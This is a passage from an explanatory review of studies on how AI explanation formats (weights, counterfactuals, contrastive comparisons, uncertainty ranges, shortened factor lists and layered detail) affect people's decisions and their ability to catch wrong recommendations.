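People who saw the weights as bars tended to concentrate more on the top skill than people who saw a ranked list, and when that skill was available only later, their plans took slightly longer (p = 0.01). The bars should have made planning easier, because they show how much each skill counts and the list shows only the order. The largest weight was 0.8 and the next was 0.5, so two courses in the second skill raise the score by 1.0, more than one course in the top skill. One participant who preferred the list worried that a long bar might make people think they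 needed summer courses.

People accepted recommendations more often when shown two counterfactuals than when shown the ranked list. When only one of the two clashed with the timetable, people could pick the one that fitted, and their plans were faster than with the list (2.13 semesters against 2.34). When both clashed, the result was even worse than with a single counterfactual. In each experiment, about three-quarters of participants preferred the other format to the ranked list, even in the first two, where the list did as well or better overall.

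These experiments give the best evidence so far that something like a weights-only explanation can help people correct a system. The list showed which factors mattered without prescribing an exact action, so people could still use facts the system lacked. It may not have the same advantage over projections that it had over counterfactuals. A forecast such as "this plan means reapplying after the summer" would have made the delay obvious, but a system without the timetable can't produce it.

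### Comparing the recommendation with a likely alternative

Most explanations give reasons for the recommended option, even if the person was wondering about something else. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that compare the system's choice with the one a person would probably have made (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*).

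The participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for invented people. One of them, Natalie, is 62, likes exercising indoors with others, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system scores each exercise by a weighted sum of how well it suits the person's fitness, goals and preferences. The researchers learned one set of weights from an expert's choices and another from ordinary people's choices. The expert's weights put pilates first for Natalie, while the other set predicts that most people would pick resistance training.

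Using the expert's weights, the system then subtracts the contributions for resistance training from those for pilates, as in the row "A minus B" for the two flats. A language model turns the factors that differ into text, explaining that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. The explanation leaves out whatever the two exercises have in common, such as suiting Natalie's preference for being indoors.

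The researchers analysed data from 628 people. After 14 decisions with the system's help, participants made five on their own. People who had seen the contrasts got 47% of these right, compared with 39% of those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% of those who had worked without AI. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was significant (p = 0.02). Showing only the differences between contributions may teach people more than listing every reason, at least over a few minutes.

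The contrasts did not help people catch the system's mistakes. The system was wrong in four of the 14 decisions, and people followed its wrong advice 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Some might have chosen those exercises anyway, because the researchers used the most tempting wrong answer as the system's mistake. But the wrong advice clearly made people's choices worse. Those who saw it chose the best exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI. Random guessing among the seven exercises would also give 14%.

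The design made these mistakes very hard to catch. Participants could check the system's answers against Natalie's description, and they got about 30% of such questions right unaided. But whenever the system was wrong, its explanation compared the recommendation with another wrong answer. In the vehicle studies, whenever the agent's first plan was wrong, its second plan was the right one, and operators with fuller displays often switched to it. Showing an alternative seems to help people reject a bad recommendation mainly when the alternative is better.

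Another group chose an exercise before seeing the system's advice, and then read why the system's choice was better than theirs. Earlier research had found that deciding first makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, but this group followed wrong advice about as often as the others. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues suspect that an argument aimed at someone's choice is more persuasive. They also cite a study of fact-checking in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when they saw evidence both for and against a claim. The exercise explanations sometimes included a point in favor of the alternative, but they always supported the system's choice.

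### Doctors and treatment recommendations

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors are better able to catch a system's mistakes, even though they often know things about a patient that the system doesn't. A 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues looked at recommendations for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Fok and Weld classify its feature-importance explanations as not allowing verification, and report that the explanations produced no complementary performance. They also cite it among studies in which explanations made people more confident or made an AI seem more useful, neither of which necessarily means better decisions.

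Upadhyay and colleagues report that, in research by Lee and Chew, both clinical experts and laypeople followed wrong AI assessments of a physical condition less often when they saw counterfactuals than when they saw feature-based explanations. This is the opposite of what happened with the internship plans. The difference may lie in how people used the counterfactuals. A doctor assessing a patient can use a counterfactual to test the system's judgement, whereas for an adviser planning courses it is a set of instructions, which people mostly followed.

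Expertise can also lead people to ignore an explanation. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a study in which judges assessing defendants before trial first misunderstood counterfactual explanations, then disregarded them and relied on their own experience. Judges who do this avoid the system's mistakes but also miss its good advice.

A projected patient outcome would be harder to verify than a projected commute. Suppose a system recommends a drug for a patient with sepsis and forecasts that her blood pressure will recover within six hours. Her doctor can judge whether this is plausible, and may know about an allergy or an earlier reaction that makes it unlikely. But the doctor can't confirm the forecast before giving the drug, and even if her blood pressure recovers on time, can't observe whether another drug would have worked faster.

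Short-term forecasts would help doctors catch a wrong recommendation more than long-term ones would. If the system also predicts a patient's blood pressure for the next hour, the doctor can compare the forecast with the monitor and change the treatment if the two diverge. The doctor can't check a forecast of whether the patient will be alive in three months until it is too late to change anything.

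## How much an explanation can show before people lose track

People need enough detail to spot a wrong recommendation, but more detail gives them more to read. Explaining the two flats in all three formats takes 13 figures: three weights, six contributions and four projections. With ten flats and eight factors, it could take 168. To reduce this number, a designer first needs to know what makes a display hard to follow.

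### Factors, options and formats

Researchers have tested the number of factors most directly. People predicted a price model's output better when they saw two coefficients than when they saw eight, and people in another study understood a robot's reward less well when it had more factors. Researchers have also varied the number of formats. Adding reward bars increased mental demand in the tank game. People who tried three displays of a driving agent most often ranked the combined display last, even though they understood the agent best with it.

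There is less evidence about the number of options. *Impact of uncertainty visualizations on multi-criteria decision-making* (Newendorp, 2024) describes a 2015 study by Behymer and colleagues. People preferred a single scatter plot of all the options for comparing them, but separate bar graphs or tables for answering questions about one option. This suggests that the best layout depends on the question, but it doesn't show how many options people can keep track of.

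None of these studies kept the information the same and varied only how much work it took to connect one display to another. Someone who sees weights in one chart and factor values in another has to match them up, multiply them and remember the results. The participant who found the driving agent's combined display confusing may have struggled with this work or just with the amount of material. Longer decision times don't distinguish between the two either, because people also take longer when they have more to read.

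One of the graphs in Behymer's study reduces the matching by showing each weight as the width of a bar. If the bar's height shows the factor value, its area is the contribution. Flat A's rent bar would be 0.5 wide and 0.4 high, with an area of 0.20. Researchers could test whether this helps by giving people the same figures in one chart or in two.

### When ranges replace single values

Newendorp's experiment, for a master's thesis at Iowa State University, measured how extra detail affects decisions. Each of the 346 participants made 12 choices between two products for a fictional shop, with up to 45 seconds per choice. A bar chart showed how well both products did on timing, cost, demand and quality, and whether each factor had low, medium or high importance. It didn't show each factor's contribution, so participants had to combine the bars with the importance labels in their heads.

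About half the participants saw a single value for each factor, and the others saw a range of likely values. Within each half, one group got no recommendation, and another got a recommendation with each product's overall score. A third group got a recommendation that also showed how much of the uncertainty came from unavailable data and how much from unpredictable data.

People chose the better product 82.3% of the time with single values and 71.4% of the time with ranges. Those with ranges were also less confident and took about 1.5 seconds longer. In the vehicle experiments, information about uncertainty sometimes helped. This may be because it pointed operators to a specific weakness in a plan, such as fog, whereas Newendorp's ranges added imprecision to eight values that people had to compare. The products' overall scores were also only 5 points apart.

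Newendorp's definition of the better product may have exaggerated the harm. Newendorp divided each value by one plus its uncertainty, so a value of 81% with 11% uncertainty counted as about 73%. People could reasonably treat a range differently. In the thesis's worked example, though, the same product still comes out ahead without this adjustment, by about 4 points instead of 5.

Among people who saw ranges, accuracy was 66% without a recommendation, 74% with the overall scores and 75% with the breakdown of uncertainty. Among people who saw single values, the thesis's averages imply accuracy of 81% to 83% in all three groups. Recommendations may therefore help most when the chart is hard to read, but the difference in benefit between ranges and single values was not statistically significant (p = 0.152).

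Every recommendation was correct, so the experiment can't show whether more detail helps people catch errors. Anyone who always followed the recommendations would have scored 100%, but people who got them still chose the wrong product about a fifth of the time, perhaps because the training video had warned them that the system wasn't always right. In an earlier pilot, the recommendations were right in 70% of the scenarios, the products differed by 10 to 20 points, and people consistently noticed the bad recommendations. Newendorp then made the products closer and the recommendations always right.

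Breaking down the uncertainty made no detectable difference to accuracy compared with showing the overall scores alone, and it added 1.6 seconds to the average decision. But people did use the breakdown, and benefited in a way that accuracy did not measure. They were more likely to want more information when the uncertainty came mainly from unavailable data, which research could supply, than when it came from unpredictable data.

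Newendorp didn't measure workload with a questionnaire. The analysis also leaves out 289 of the 773 respondents, who completed less than 80% of the survey. If people who struggled with the fuller displays were more likely to quit, the results would understate how hard those displays were.

### A short list that still accounts for the result

One way to show less is to leave out factors that the result doesn't depend on. Erwig and Kumar do this in three steps, which they call merging, filtering and aggregating.

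For the flats, merging means subtracting flat B's contributions from flat A's, which gives −0.15 for rent, +0.15 for commute and +0.06 for quiet. The negative differences form the "barrier" that the winner has to overcome, here 0.15. Filtering then looks for a "minimal dominating set", the smallest group of positive differences that satisfies

sum of the chosen advantages > size of the barrier

Commute alone doesn't qualify, because its contribution is 0.15 and it must exceed 0.15, and quiet alone is much too small. Together they come to 0.21, which is enough. The explanation could read, "Flat A costs more, but its shorter commute and quieter location outweigh that."

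(Erwig and Kumar's text asks for the fewest factors possible, but their formula requires only that the set would fail without any one of its members. Against a barrier of 0.10, the formula would accept two factors worth 0.06 and 0.05 even if a single factor worth 0.11 were available.)

The short list guarantees that the winner would still win if it lost every advantage left off the list. In the car example, the BMW's lead of 0.07 on safety exceeds the barrier of 0.04, so the BMW would beat the Honda even if it were no more comfortable.

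The guarantee doesn't cover an omitted advantage that is really a disadvantage. Suppose flat A's commute took 9 minutes instead of 10. The commute advantage would rise from 0.15 to 0.156, enough to exceed the barrier alone, so the explanation would no longer mention quiet. But quiet would still account for 0.06 of flat A's total lead of 0.066. If flat A were actually slightly noisier than flat B, flat B should win, but the explanation would give the reader no reason to check the noise levels.

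Aggregating helps when there are many factors. In one of Erwig and Kumar's examples, a state transport department, consultants and county officials choose a material for bridges in Wisconsin. Each group weighs six criteria, which gives 18 differences between the top two materials. Reinforced concrete narrowly beats prestressed concrete, 0.3204 to 0.3194. The minimal dominating set contains 12 of the 18 differences, which is too many for most readers.

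Adding up the differences by criterion gives six figures. Reinforced concrete loses 0.0339 on maintenance and gains a total of 0.0349 on the other five criteria. Adding up the differences by group gives three figures, and the transport department's preference for reinforced concrete outweighs the opposite preference of the other two groups. Both summaries are correct, but someone who reads only the second won't learn that the winning option, reinforced concrete, needs more maintenance.

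Erwig and Kumar tested the method on randomly generated problems, not on users. On average, it removed 55% to 60% of the differences even when the top two options were within 1% of each other. It removed more when the gap was larger, so it shortens explanations least in close decisions, where people may need the most help.

These figures also make the explanations look shorter than they are, because they count the advantages in the set but not the barrier. By this measure, the method leaves out a third of the material in the flats example, but the sentence about flat A still mentions all three factors. It is unclear whether a shorter list would help people catch mistakes. The exercise explanations that Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested also left out what two options had in common. People learned more from them but followed wrong advice just as often.

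### What people say they prefer

People often prefer more detailed explanations. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked 216 people to choose between pairs of explanations for online adverts and refused loans. Each pair consisted of a counterfactual and a ranking of the factors that had mattered most, one containing three factors and the other six. The researchers' estimates imply that, other things being equal, a typical participant would choose six factors over three about 66% of the time for adverts and 72% of the time for loans.

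In a second study, 960 people chose between explanations of a lender's decisions to grant or refuse large or small loans. They again preferred six factors, although the difference was not significant for refusals of small loans. They preferred rankings to counterfactuals for granted loans but had no clear preference for refused ones. This makes sense, because a refused applicant can use a counterfactual to see what would have to change.

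Ramon and colleagues asked people to choose on behalf of a character in a short story, so their choices may not match what they would want for themselves. Six factors is still a short list, so the studies show that three can feel like too few but don't show when a list becomes too long.

Ahn, Lin and colleagues found a similar preference in data from 2022 (*Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, 2025). They gave each of 698 people one of six situations, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis, and asked them to rank six written explanations. One explanation listed all the causes, including facts in the person's favour. The others gave a counterfactual or compared the person with someone else or with their own past.

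People ranked the complete explanation highest overall and for trust, usefulness and helping them understand the decision. But they ranked it worse than most of the others for making it easy to tell important information from unimportant. When a loan was refused, however, the most popular explanations were the counterfactual and a comparison with a successful applicant.

In their comments, people most often praised explanations for being easy or clear. They may have found a complete list easy enough because it was only a paragraph long. They also read all six explanations before ranking them, so a short one may have looked incomplete next to one that covered everything.

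In the 2024 study *Evaluation of the User-centric Explanation Strategies for Interactive Recommenders*, Buzcu, Kuru and colleagues asked 80 people to rate explanations of three recommended recipes. Some explanations described the recommended recipe, and others compared it with a similar one that the system had not recommended. Participants rated the comparisons slightly lower and found them less clear. The researchers conclude that people favour concise explanations.

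But Buzcu and colleagues didn't vary length separately. The comparisons also introduced a second recipe, which the system chose because it was similar and which people may not have been considering. When the researchers analysed the three ways of recommending recipes separately, comparisons did significantly worse in only one. These results are closer to those of Ahn and colleagues than they first appear, because some of Ahn's participants also disliked comparisons with other people. People may welcome more facts about their own case but be less interested in facts about another.

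There is little support for tailoring the amount of detail to a person's way of thinking. Ahn and colleagues measured decision styles, such as searching thoroughly or relying on intuition, and found mostly weak, indirect links to how much people valued explanations. Ramon and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning wanted the factors in loan explanations to be more specific, but did not want more of them. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) concludes that people's enjoyment of effortful thinking may not account for differences in their accuracy or cognitive load.

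These preferences don't show whether people would decide better with more detail. The loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI* also measured performance. In it, 288 people each decided on eight applications. Explanations based on the applicant's features did not improve accuracy over the other kinds of AI help. People found counterfactuals harder to understand, but they reported less cognitive load with them and relied more on the AI, particularly when it was right.

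More information does not always increase workload. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, people reported less mental demand and effort with explanations than without, though the overall workload score did not change significantly. The same people rated the task both ways, so practice could account for some of the improvement if the explanations came second.

### Detail in stages or on request

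A designer could let people decide how much detail to see if neither their ratings nor their thinking style shows how much to give them. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends starting with a short explanation that people can expand, especially when they are tired or busy. It bases this on comments by users and experts. One expert complained of explanations with "30 plots slapped down", and users said they would rather have guidance than see everything at once.

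These comments support a short first layer, but they don't show that it helps people make better decisions. They also suggest that people often read only the first sentence of a long text, and those readers may not open a second layer.

A quarter of first-time users in Eifler and colleagues' planning study never asked for an explanation. The people who most need the details may also be the least likely to open them, since participants in Spillner and colleagues' study spent less time on the AI's advice when it matched their own first choice.

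People who read only the first layer could miss the wrong office address. If that layer shows only that flat A has a shorter commute, someone who likes the flat has no reason to look further. The 10-minute journey time that would reveal the mistake is in the second layer. Adding "10 minutes" to the first layer takes two words and lets anyone who knows the journey object at once. The method for converting minutes to a score can stay in the second layer, since few people could use it to notice the error.

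Erwig and Kumar's method instead picks the advantages that justify the result, whether or not the reader can check them. A designer who wants people to catch mistakes should also include facts that the reader is likely to know and that would change the recommendation if corrected. The system could open the second layer automatically when two options are close, because even a small mistake could then change the winner. This would still miss a large mistake that had given the wrong option a comfortable lead.

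An experiment could test this by giving people the same information all at once, in automatic stages or on request, with some recommendations based on a false fact. It would need to record who opened the detail, how much effort they reported and whether they rejected the bad recommendations. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) studies part of this question, comparing mental demand and stress in breast cancer care as explanations go from none to increasingly detailed. It argues that too much detail can take extra effort to process. But comparing levels of detail can't show whether a doctor who starts with the shortest explanation would ask for a longer one when the system is wrong.
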